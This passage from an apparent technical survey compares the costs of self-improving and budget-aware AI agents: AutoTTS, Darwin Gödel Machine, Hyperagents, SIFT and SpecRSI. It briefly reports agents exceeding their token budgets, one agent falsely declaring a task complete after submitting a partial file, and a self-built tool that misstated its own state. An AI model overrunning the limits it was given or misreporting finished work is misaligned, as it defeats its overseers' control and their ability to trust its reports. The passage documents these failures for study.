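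*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) finds that in competitive programming, independent attempts consistently beat a step-by-step agent, both at equal cost and at equal numbers of model calls. The agent often spent much of its budget on unproductive refinements. The experiments cover only one agent framework, and the paper does not extend the claim to software engineering, where an agent learns more from each interaction. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares both approaches with changing the harness.

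Each check also leaves less of the budget for other checks. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of checks so that as many candidates as possible reliably pass. For an improver, the corresponding decision is how many of its utility calls to use on rescoring a promising candidate.

### AutoTTS: a budget rule written by a coding agent

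People designed most of these rules by hand. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTTS, a system in which a coding agent writes the rule instead. The rule, called a controller, manages several attempts at a mathematics problem. It can start a new attempt, extend one by 500 tokens, read an attempt's current answer, drop an attempt, or stop and give a final answer.

Zheng and colleagues generated the attempts in advance, so testing a controller takes no model calls. For each problem, they stored 128 attempts from each of four small Qwen3 models, together with the answer after every 500 tokens. The controller only decides which stored text to read. They ran each controller on 64 random selections of the stored attempts and averaged the results.

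The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote five controllers one after another. Before each, it could read the code, scores and decision records of the earlier ones. The whole search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90. The winning controller works as follows:

- It tracks how strongly the finished attempts agree, using a running average so that one lucky cluster of equal answers does not end the run.
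- It stops when this average is high and not falling.
- It starts more attempts when agreement stops growing, and gives extra steps to attempts that support the leading answer.
- It drops an attempt only after repeated disagreement, and always keeps at least two active.

Every controller had to derive all its settings from a single number, $\beta$, which sets how freely it uses its budget. In preliminary tests, the agent had written controllers with up to ten separate settings and tuned them too closely to the search problems. Without the $\beta$ rule, average accuracy fell from 53.1 to 49.0 percent because the controller stopped too early. Without the decision records, accuracy was 51.6 percent and token use was 43 percent higher.

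The agent searched on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows average accuracy and tokens per problem on two 2025 competitions not used in the search. The hand-written rule draws one attempt at a time and stops when enough attempts give the same answer.

| Model | Majority vote of 64 | Hand-written stopping rule | AutoTTS, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
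| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.2%, 914,000 | 23.2%, 617,000 | 21.8%, 254,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.3%, 1,094,000 | 34.3%, 594,000 | 38.6%, 344,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1%, 1,128,000 | 60.2%, 333,000 | 59.8%, 349,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8%, 1,196,000 | 62.8%, 486,000 | 61.1%, 379,000 |

Zheng and colleagues report that AutoTTS used about 69.5 percent fewer tokens than the majority vote at the same average accuracy, and about 35 percent fewer than the hand-written rule. The average accuracies match only because of the 1.7B model, since AutoTTS was slightly less accurate with the other three. One AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points, and averaging over many selections of attempts doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few problems. The controller also saved tokens on a science benchmark and with a model from another family.

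The $39.90 appears to cover the search alone. Generating the stored attempts for the 30 search problems took about 230 million tokens, going by Zheng and colleagues' token counts. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, that adds $23, for a total of about $63. The controller would repay this total after about 840 problems if it replaced the majority vote, and after about 3,600 if it replaced the hand-written rule. These problems are unusually long, so it would take more problems to break even on easier questions.

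Replay works here because the controller only decides how much of each attempt to run and never changes what the model writes. An improver like STOP's puts its previous solution into the next prompt, so every new rule for choosing that solution leads to text that was never stored, and testing the improver requires new model calls.

### Agents that know how much budget is left

STOP's improvers can look up their remaining allowance in the model object. An agent that works in a conversation needs the number in its prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, added a short display of used and remaining tool calls after every step of a web research agent. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require persistent searching, they obtained these results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

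| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without display | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Without display | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With display | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With the display, the agent reached about the same accuracy with a tenth of the search limit. The actual reduction in searches was smaller, since the agent without the display used only 14 of its 100 searches on average. It usually stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. With the display and a limit of 100, accuracy rose to 14.6 percent.

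Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, that plans its searches and checks each proposed answer. Depending on the check and the remaining budget, it accepts the answer, continues with the same approach or tries another. It reached 18.7 percent when it stopped at the first accepted answer, and 15.4 percent without the check. When it used the remaining budget for further attempts and then chose among the accepted answers, it reached 24.6 percent.

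An agent that knows its remaining budget may still misjudge how much the rest of the task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on four kinds of task. They then showed each model the beginnings of its own runs and asked it either to give a range for how much more of the budget the run would use or to say that success was impossible. On every kind of task, every model underestimated the amount more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still considered success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping whenever a model declared the task impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

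Agents can also stop far too early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), one agent with a 5-million-token budget submitted a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Developers have begun to address both problems. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents with a prompt that gives the remaining tokens after each step and requires a spending plan for the next. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a test feature for several Claude models, shows the model a countdown that covers its thinking, tool calls, tool results and output.

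A token countdown does not control running time. As *Timely Machine* (2026) points out, an agent's total time is the time the model spends writing plus the time its tools take. An improver whose utility runs a long simulation could reach its time limit with most of its tokens unused, so it needs to see how much time and how many tokens remain.

The countdown from Anthropic is advisory. Language models do not reliably keep limits that are stated only in text, so a program outside the agent has to enforce them. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets between 2023 and 2026. Enforcement is harder when attempts run in parallel, because two sub-agents may read the same remaining budget before either deducts its own usage. In Khan's test, a counter with this flaw let agents exceed the budget in all 30 runs, while a counter that only one sub-agent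 could use at a time never did.

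## What self-rewriting agents have cost to produce

An agent that stays within its budget on every task can still be expensive to produce. Published totals for systems that search over agents' code range from about $15 to $22,000. The choice of test tasks probably explains more of this range than the search method does.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, described Meta Agent Search, in which the improver itself never changes. A language model, the meta agent, writes other agents in Python. Each iteration has four steps:

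1. The meta agent reads an archive of all earlier agents and their scores, thinks of a new design and writes one Python function for it.
2. It reviews its own code twice, for novelty and for mistakes.
3. The new agent answers a set of validation questions. If it crashes, the meta agent repairs it and tries again, up to five times.
4. The agent joins the archive with its score.

Hu and colleagues ran 30 iterations on each of four benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science. Each iteration produced one candidate agent, which answered 128 questions on each of the first three benchmarks, or 32 questions five times each on the last. The 120 candidates gave 16,320 answers in total, not counting any repeats after crashes. GPT-4o wrote the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

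The usual figure for the cost of this search is $300, which *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives for comparison with its own system. The comparison implies that the $300 covers all four benchmarks, which works out to $2.50 per candidate. If it covers only one, each candidate cost $10.

The search rewarded only accuracy, and the agents it found are expensive to run. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent writes five solutions, collects four comments on each, revises each three times and makes a final choice. This takes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, according to its code. The agent solved 13.7 percent of the puzzles, against 6.0 percent for a single call and 8.0 percent for combining five answers. Hu and colleagues leave cost and speed as goals for later work.

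### Gödel Agent and the price of a long history

Gödel Agent rewrites itself while it runs. It can read its own code in Python's memory, replace any part of it (including the part that makes the changes), score itself on validation questions and then start the next iteration. GPT-4o makes the changes, and GPT-3.5 answers the questions.

Yin and colleagues report that a complete process of 30 self-improvements across the same four benchmarks cost about $15. If each benchmark got 30, one self-improvement cost about 12.5 cents. A self-improvement costs less than a tested candidate because the agent decides when to run a test, and some iterations only analyze results or repair errors. The experiments used six independent runs per benchmark, so they cost about $90 in total if the $15 covers one run on each.

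Testing was not the largest item. Yin and colleagues name the agent's growing history as the main source of cost. Suppose each iteration adds $h$ tokens to the history and the agent sends all of it with every prompt. After $n$ iterations, with one prompt each, the model has read

$$h(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{h\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of history. For 30 iterations that is $465h$, and for 60 it is $1{,}830h$, almost four times as much. The cost of testing only doubles. If an iteration adds 4,000 tokens and a test takes 50,000, the history costs more than the tests in any run longer than 24 iterations. It also goes to the more expensive model. A system can avoid this growth by showing the model only part of its history. The general search loop in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) has a separate step that selects which archived agents go into the next prompt.

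Yin and colleagues attribute Gödel Agent's twentyfold saving over Meta Agent Search to faster convergence. Both systems allowed 30 iterations and used validation sets of the same size, so part of the gap probably comes from Gödel Agent testing less often and producing agents that make fewer calls per question. The two systems' final scores were within two points of each other on three benchmarks. In mathematics, Gödel Agent reached 64.2 percent and Meta Agent Search 53.4, but Meta Agent Search reached 67.5 percent when Hu and colleagues started it with an empty archive. In 100 trials of Gödel Agent on the mathematics benchmark, 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with, which raises the average cost of a successful run by about 16 percent.

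### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its staged tests

The next systems work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, where a single attempt can take dozens of steps. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) presents SICA, an agent that solves coding tasks and edits its own code. Unusually, SICA tries to improve its cost and speed as well as its benchmark score. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that its score rose from 17 to 53 percent on a random subset of the benchmark.

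Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Their system starts from one coding agent that has a command line and a simple file editor. In each iteration it picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few working offspring. A second model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. The new agent goes through up to three stages of testing:

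1. Ten tasks show whether it can still edit code. If it cannot, the system discards it.
2. Fifty more tasks give a rough estimate of its ability.
3. If it solves more than 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it gets another 140.

The third stage adds precision where it matters most to the search. For an agent that solves half its tasks, the standard error falls from about 6.5 percentage points after 60 tasks to about 3.5 after 200.

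Zhang and colleagues' run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per candidate. The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. They put the cost of 60 tasks at $350, or $5.83 per task, so the 140 tasks added in the third stage cost about $817 for each candidate that reaches it. Testing all 80 candidates on all 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000.

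Zhang and colleagues do not divide the total of about $22,000 into proposing and testing, but their other figures allow an estimate. About 51 percent of the 80 candidates, or 41, could still edit code, and testing those on 60 tasks each costs $14,350. This assumes that broken agents stop early and cost almost nothing. If writing a change costs as much as solving one benchmark task, since the same model does both, the 80 changes cost about $470, for a sum of about $14,800. The other $7,200 would have gone to third-stage tests and to the better agents, which the researchers say cost more to run.

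Two simpler versions of the system help check this estimate. One never updated the agent that writes the changes, and the other kept no archive. In both, only 32.5 percent of candidates could still edit code. The same assumptions give about $9,600 for 80 candidates, close to the reported cost of about $10,000 for each version, so proposing changes was probably only a few percent of the $22,000. The comparison also shows that staged testing saves most when a search produces few working agents, since the full system's 15 additional working agents added about $5,250 to its cost. The two cheaper versions reached 39.0 and 23.0 percent. A fourth version, which always branched from the best agent so far, as SICA does, reached 39.7 percent.

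On Polyglot, a benchmark of short programming exercises in several languages, running 60 tasks with the smaller model o3-mini cost $5. Testing all 80 candidates therefore cost at most about $400. The larger Claude model still wrote the changes, which at $5.83 each would cost about $470, slightly more than the tests. Running 60 tasks on SWE-bench cost 70 times as much as running 60 on Polyglot, although the search method was the same.

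Whether the $22,000 was well spent depends on which agent the new one is compared with. If a solved task is worth $20 and the new agent costs $2 more per attempt than the first one, its 30 additional solved tasks per 100 attempts yield a net gain of $4 per attempt, which recovers the $22,000 after 5,500 attempts. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude. The search produced no improvement over that agent, though it did provide evidence that such a search can work.

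A selected agent can also stop being useful before it breaks even if the underlying model changes. The SWE-bench agent kept its lead when Zhang and colleagues switched it to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5 percent against 19.0 percent for the first agent. But the agent selected on Polyglot led by only 1.2 to 1.3 points on that benchmark when either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini.

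### Hyperagents: a cost account in tokens

People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for deciding what to improve, and the system cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which solves tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents.

In the main experiment, hyperagents learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Zhang and colleagues estimate the tokens for a run of 100 iterations as follows:

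$$\underbrace{33\text{M}}_{\text{proposing}} + \underbrace{100 \times 0.506\text{M}}_{\text{testing}} = 83.6\text{M}.$$

Testing thus accounts for 61 percent of the tokens and proposing for 39 percent. This estimate assumes that every candidate takes all the tests, but the tests are also staged. A candidate starts with ten papers and three reward functions, and continues to 100 papers and six reward functions only if it has some success on both. If fewer than about 61 percent of candidates continue, proposing uses more tokens than testing.

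The balance also changes with the benchmark. The next table uses the paper's token counts for testing and assumes a proposal always takes 0.33 million tokens, the average in the main experiment.

| Test tasks per candidate | Tokens for testing | Share of tokens spent on proposing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Polyglot exercises | 0.89 million | 27% |
| 100 papers and 6 reward functions | 0.506 million | 39% |
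| 100 solutions to olympiad problems, to be graded | 0.11 million | 75% |

When tests are this short, using fewer tokens for testing can reduce the total by at most a quarter, so it is better to look for savings in the meta agent's prompts.

### Improvement@k

An improver's value lies in the agents it produces, so Zhang and colleagues measure that directly. They hold a meta agent $M$ fixed, give it a task agent $A$, and let it produce up to $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants. If $S$ is the score on a fixed set of tasks and $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ is the set of new agents, then

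$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}^{(k)}} S(A') - S(A).$$

If $A$ scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, improvement@50 is 0.35. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose the best agent by its score on validation tasks and measured the gain on separate test tasks.

The researchers tested meta agents on grading olympiad solutions, a task none of the agents had done before. The initial meta agent had a median improvement@50 of 0.0, compared with 0.63 for meta agents from earlier hyperagent runs on papers and robots. Transferring only the meta agent and starting from the original task agent gave 0.62, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Transferring only the task agent gave 0.10, with a wide confidence interval.

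The task agents started at zero because they did not give their grades in the required format, so part of the 0.63 gain comes from correcting that. The measure also treats a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 as equal to a rise from 0.0 to 0.1, though the second is usually much easier. Like STOP's limit on model calls, it caps the number of modifications but not the resources each one uses.

Improvement@k is a form of the direct test that STOP avoided because it takes so much computation. By the token counts above, 50 modifications and their tests take about 22 million tokens, 200 times as many as testing one task agent. Zhang and colleagues used improvement@k only after the search had finished. They chose which hyperagents to transfer using scores already in the archive. For each agent, they averaged its descendants' gains over it, multiplying each gain by 0.6 for every generation separating the two,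 so a ten-point gain two generations later counts as 3.6. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in the next section, also judges agents by their descendants, but during the search.

These results allow a rough estimate of when a better improver saves more tokens than it took to produce. With a transferred meta agent, a run scored 0.63 in grading after 50 iterations, while a hyperagent run from scratch scored 0.61 after 200. At 0.44 million tokens per iteration, running 150 fewer iterations saves 66 million tokens. The run that produced the meta agent took about 83.6 million, so on these figures the total savings exceed that amount on the second new domain. The number of domains needed may be higher, because the run from scratch may have come close to 0.61 well before its last iteration.

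### Why the totals cannot be ranked

| System | Reported total | Candidates | Average per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent, four benchmarks | $15 | Up to 120 | At least $0.125 |
| Meta Agent Search, four benchmarks | $300 | 120 | $2.50 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | $22,000 | 80 | $275 |
| Hyperagents, papers and robots | 83.6 million tokens | 100 | 836,000 tokens |

Converting the last row into dollars requires a token price, which varies by model and between input and output. At a hypothetical average of $2 per million tokens, the hyperagent run would cost $167, less than Meta Agent Search. At $10, it would cost $836. Prices also affect the split between proposing and testing, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet rewrote the agents while GPT-4o judged the papers. If rewriting tokens cost twice as much as testing tokens, proposing would rise from 39 to 57 percent of the total. STOP's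 figure of about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round is even harder to convert because it doesn't include prompt lengths.

Token counts can also leave out most of the computation. The robot tests account for about 1 percent of the hyperagents' testing tokens, but scoring each reward function requires using it to train a robot in a physics simulator. A run with full tests involves 600 of these training runs, and the count of 83.6 million tokens doesn't include their processor time.

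Most totals cover one successful run, but the full experiments cost more. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the main SWE-bench run and the two simpler versions with published costs come to $42,000. That excludes the preliminary runs Zhang, Hu and colleagues used to set the 40 percent threshold. The hyperagent experiments ran every method five times, using about 418 million tokens for the main method alone. Someone who only wants a better agent could skip the comparisons but would still have to pay for runs that fail.

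All the totals leave out human work, which can determine whether a system works at all. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0.0 at predicting whether papers would be accepted, because people had written its instructions for coding. After researchers rewrote those instructions for the new task, it scored 0.59. Hyperagents scored 0.71 without such help, though the difference was not statistically significant. If hyperagents only match the customized version, they save the researchers' time, which a count of tokens or dollars for model calls doesn't include.

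## Experiments that make selection cheaper

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search cost $22,000, most of it for benchmark tests, and only one of its 80 candidates was the final choice. Later experiments try to find equally good agents with less testing by spreading the tests differently, reading a candidate's code instead of running it, testing several edits at once, choosing more informative tasks, or searching without a benchmark. *TextBO*, a method for improving prompts, is also based on the observation that reliable feedback often costs far more than generating candidates.

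### Testing agents one task at a time

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on tasks in blocks. An agent that has failed nine tasks in a row still gets the next one, while an older agent with some successes waits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) separates creating agents from testing them. At each step, its system either creates one new agent or tests one existing agent on one task.

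They also change what makes an agent worth developing further. An agent's own benchmark score predicts only weakly how good its descendants will become, so the system looks at the agent's clade, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

$$\text{value}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved in the clade of } a}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade of } a}.$$

Suppose agent A solved 4 of 10 tasks and its children solved 12 of 20, while agent B solved 5 of 10 and its children solved 6 of 20. B's own score is higher, but A has the higher value, 0.53 to 0.37, because the value also counts the children's results. The search is therefore more likely to continue from A.

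The search works as follows:

1. It compares the number of agents with $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. If there are no more agents than that, it creates another. Otherwise it runs a test.
2. To create an agent, it chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, with one random draw per clade. Clades with few tests have widely scattered draws, so they sometimes win. As the budget runs down, the draws concentrate on the best clades.
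3. To run a test, it chooses an agent in the same way, but from each agent's own results. Strong agents therefore get more tests and count for more in their clade's value.
4. At the end, it returns the agent with the best pessimistic estimate, the first percentile of its plausible success rates. An agent that solved all of its three tasks gets about 0.32, and one that solved 30 of 50 gets about 0.44.

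With 800 tests, the first rule allows about 55 agents, averaging 14 or 15 tests each. At 60 tests per agent, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents. The last rule guards against picking an agent that scored well by luck.

Wang and colleagues gave SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and their own system the same starting agent, the same models and 800 tests each.

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU hours | Polyglot | CPU hours |
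|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in processor time probably comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which leaves fewer reserved processors idle. It did not come from testing less, since all three systems had the same allowance of tests. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks out of 60 than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

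The evidence for the clade measure itself is stronger. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each system's measure and the best score among an agent's descendants. For the clade measure, the correlations were 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after they removed the results that overlapped most directly with the outcome. The correlations were 0.29 and 0.38 for the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for those that guide SICA. However, each system produced its own tree of agents, so the correlations may differ partly because the trees do.

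They also prove that a search with perfect knowledge of these values could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only self-modifications, not tests or proofs, use up the budget. It therefore leaves out the resources used for selection, which the experiments were meant to reduce.

In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. With GPT-5 as its model, the resulting agent solved 57.3 percent of the 300 tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. The best officially checked agent designed by people, which used a different model, solved 56.7 percent, or two fewer tasks.

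### Judging candidates without running them

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes SIFT, which adds a language-model judge to the Darwin Gödel Machine's setup. Before SIFT runs the expensive tests, the judge reads the code of two agents and predicts which is more likely to perform well. The judge has no access to the benchmark tasks or any results.

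For each new agent, SIFT takes these steps:

1. It picks a parent at random, with probabilities that depend on the parent's rank with the judge, $r_b$, its rank by benchmark accuracy, $r_a$, and the number of times $v$ that it has already been a parent. The best rank is zero:

$$P \propto \frac{e^{-(r_b + r_a)}}{1 + v}.$$

2. A language model looks for a weakness in the parent and writes a change to its code. A quick test on four tasks removes broken agents.
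3. The judge compares the new agent with up to ten of the strongest existing ones.
4. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results, turns all the wins and losses so far into a strength $\theta$ for every agent.
5. The new agent joins a queue for a 50-task test, in which agents with better ranks go first. While it waits, SIFT assigns it its parent's accuracy and can already use it as a parent.

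The Bradley-Terry model assumes that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

Under the model, an agent with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT fits the strengths to all the recorded comparisons together, so it can rank two agents that the judge never compared directly. It also adds a few artificial wins and losses to every pair. Without them, an agent that had won its only two comparisons could receive an unlimited strength.

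Fu and colleagues report what each step costs:

| Step | Cost | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing one change | $0.12 | 11 minutes |
| One comparison by the judge | $0.044 | 15 seconds |
| Ten comparisons, the maximum per agent | $0.44 | 2.5 minutes |
| Testing one agent on 50 Polyglot tasks | $6.00 | 2.6 hours |

Judging an agent costs about 7 percent as much as testing it. Judging therefore reduces the total cost if it lets the search skip more than about one test in 14 without losing a good agent.

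On the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 tasks, with a small Qwen model doing the coding, SIFT reached 31.1 percent after 224 CPU hours and $34.30 in model calls. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5 percent after 347 CPU hours. SIFT used 35 percent less processor time, but its lead in accuracy was less than two tasks. With GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of a larger Qwen model, SIFT reached 32.0 percent after 188 CPU hours.

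The gain was larger when OpenAI's o3-mini did the coding. SIFT reached 35.1 percent, compared with 29.8 percent without the judge and 30.7 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Three repetitions of the SIFT run scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent, all above both comparison figures. SIFT scored 31.6 percent with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the judge.

The paper gives two sets of figures for the o3-mini run. Its text lists 30 new agents, $150 and 42 CPU hours, while its resource table lists 20 agents, $86.80 and 59 CPU hours. This report uses the table's figures because they show the judge's share separately. The judge cost $15.70, or 18 percent of the total. At the unit costs above, ten comparisons for each of 20 agents would have cost $8.80, so those unit costs understate the cost of judging in this run.

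Fu and colleagues found that the judge ranked agents more accurately when it saw their complete files than when it saw only the successive edits to each agent. Across 50 agents, the rank correlation with actual Polyglot scores rose from 0.40 to 0.68, and the price of a comparison rose from 0.8 to 1.1 cents. Showing each pair a second time in reverse order nearly doubled the price and did not help when the judge saw complete files.

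### When the judge was right and the benchmark was wrong

The most striking result comes from Terminal-Bench. Fu and colleagues ran one search with the judge and one without, each limited to 30 new agents. They tested candidates on a fixed set of 50 tasks, then ran the selected agents three times on all 89:

| Agent | Score during the search | Average of three full tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
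| Search with judge, the judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |
| Search with judge, highest score | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Search without judge, highest score | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |

The agent with the best search score seemed to solve five more tasks than the agent the search started from, but it turned out slightly worse. The judge's first choice scored one task lower than the top-scoring agent during the search but was clearly better afterwards. SIFT's standard rule returns the agent with the highest measured accuracy, so it would have returned the 28.1 percent agent.

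The code explains part of the difference. The top scorer's main addition was a program for checking its own work, but it was off by default. The judge noted that it "likely does nothing on default runs", which a reader can learn from the code but not from the score. The agent's new command-line tool also started a fresh session on every call while telling the model that earlier settings still applied. The judge's favorite had a command line that kept its state between calls, with time limits and shortened output.

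The experiment ran only one search per condition, so nobody knows how often the judge would win. The judge, GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, was also stronger than GPT-5 mini, which did the coding, so part of the gain may come from bringing a better model into the search. A second search used the weaker GPT-5 as the judge. Its ranking correlated with the full scores about as well as GPT-5.4's (0.71 against 0.72), so it could identify promising agents. But it could not reliably pick the best of them, because it put only half of the pairs among the five agents it ranked highest in the right order, which is no better than chance.

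A test on 60 SWE-bench tasks found a smaller effect in the same direction. Fu and colleagues took the top two agents from a search with the judge and the top two from a search without it, and ran each agent three more times. In those runs, the agents from the search with the judge averaged 51.4 percent, and the other two averaged 46.7 percent. The agent ranked second with the judge did better than the one ranked first.

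### Testing only the last of several edits

Some improvements take several edits, and a search that tests after every edit also tests each intermediate version. It can instead make three edits in a row and test only the result, which saves two of the three tests if every edit is sound. But if each edit has an independent 80 percent chance of being sound, all three are sound only 51 percent of the time, and a failed test does not show which edit was at fault.

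Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens*, call their version of this idea SpecRSI. The name refers to speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several words and a large one checks them together. SpecRSI starts from a fully tested agent and a fixed list of required checks, which it cannot edit. It then repeats these steps:

1. A solver works out which combinations of outstanding checks would complete the testing of a version within the remaining budget.
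2. A trained scorer predicts how much verified improvement would follow from each option, counting later edits and checks.
3. A trained policy picks one option. It can draft further edits, even on a version whose tests are incomplete, run a group of checks, or stop.
4. When it stops, SpecRSI returns the best version that has completed and satisfied every required check. If none beats the starting agent, it returns the starting agent.

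After every three complete searches from the same starting point, SpecRSI trains the model that proposes improvements to favor the edits and choices from searches that achieved more verified improvement than the others. Unlike STOP, SpecRSI changes this model's weights.

Xu and colleagues compared it with a system that reduces testing in another way. *Janus* (2026) has a language model write programs that predict a candidate's real score with little compute, corrects these programs with real results, and keeps improving them along with the candidates. On average over five design tasks, Janus achieved 99 percent as much improvement as a search without such predictors, using 59.1 percent fewer real evaluations.

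Both systems had the same limit on real evaluations. The table shows each system's gain in score over the starting program, averaged over five repetitions. The scores are unitless.

| Task | Evaluation calls | Janus | SpecRSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery model | 140 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Network queue control | 130 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Optical component | 160 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Chemical reactor | 135 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
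| Inventory and delivery | 120 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

SpecRSI's gains are 60 to 96 percent larger. However, the limits apply to a single search, and SpecRSI's improver had already learned from earlier searches. Xu and colleagues list the resources used for that training separately. They also built their own versions of the last three tasks.

For example, one task was to adjust the parameters of a simulated battery until its voltage matched a target curve. Janus changed two parameters one at a time and ran an 800-second simulation after each change. Its predictor then rejected the two changes together. SpecRSI drafted three changes in a row, made one quick check that the values were physically possible, and ran one simulation. Over five repetitions of this task, SpecRSI gained 0.146 on average, compared with 0.066 for Janus, and used 7 percent fewer tokens.

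Drafting ahead explains only part of the result. In a separate test without it, choosing checks in groups instead of one at a time raised the average gain from 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points and cut the search cost by 6 percent. A check that is useless on its own can be worth running if it completes the evidence for a good version.

Planning what to test also uses tokens. Xu and colleagues tested SpecRSI with smaller budgets for drafting and checking, and counted the planning separately. At a tenth of the normal budget, a search used about 44,000 tokens, of which 6,300 went to drafting and checking and 35,700, or 81 percent of the total, went to planning and related predictions. Such planning makes sense when each test is a long simulation, but for a quick test it could easily use more compute than it saves.

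### Choosing which tasks to run

A search can also keep testing every candidate but use fewer tasks. Many benchmark tasks do little to distinguish candidates, because every candidate solves them or none does. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) found that such tasks made up more than 70 percent of the set throughout their searches. The informative tasks also change during a search, because a better harness solves tasks that used to separate good candidates from bad ones.

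Their method picks new tasks for each round of candidates:

1. It tests two starting harnesses on all the tasks, which gives each task a first success rate $p$.
2. It gives each task a weight based on $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a task that half the candidates solved, 0.09 for one that 90 percent solved, and zero for one that all or none solved. Tasks with few results so far get extra weight, and so do tasks that no candidate has solved yet.
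3. It draws a sample of tasks, favoring those with high weights, and tests the new candidates on it.
4. It estimates what each candidate would have scored on the full set, and finally returns the one with the highest estimate.

The fourth step is necessary because candidates from different rounds face different tasks, and the sample contains too many tasks of medium difficulty. Let $x_t$ be the candidate's result on task $t$, $p_t$ the earlier success rate, and $\pi_t$ the probability that the sample includes the task. For a set of $N$ tasks, the estimate on Terminal-Bench is

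$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all } t} p_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{sampled } t} \frac{x_t - p_t}{\pi_t}.$$

The first term is what an average earlier candidate would score. The second adds the differences between the candidate's results and that average, with more weight on rarely sampled tasks. If a candidate solves a task that every earlier candidate solved, the estimate doesn't change. If it fails that task, the estimate drops by 20 points, assuming a set of 100 tasks and a 5 percent chance that the task was selected. The estimate is right on average but can be far off for a single candidate. Another formula, which the researchers use for text classification, gave one Terminal-Bench candidate an estimate of 85.9 percent after it had solved one task out of three.

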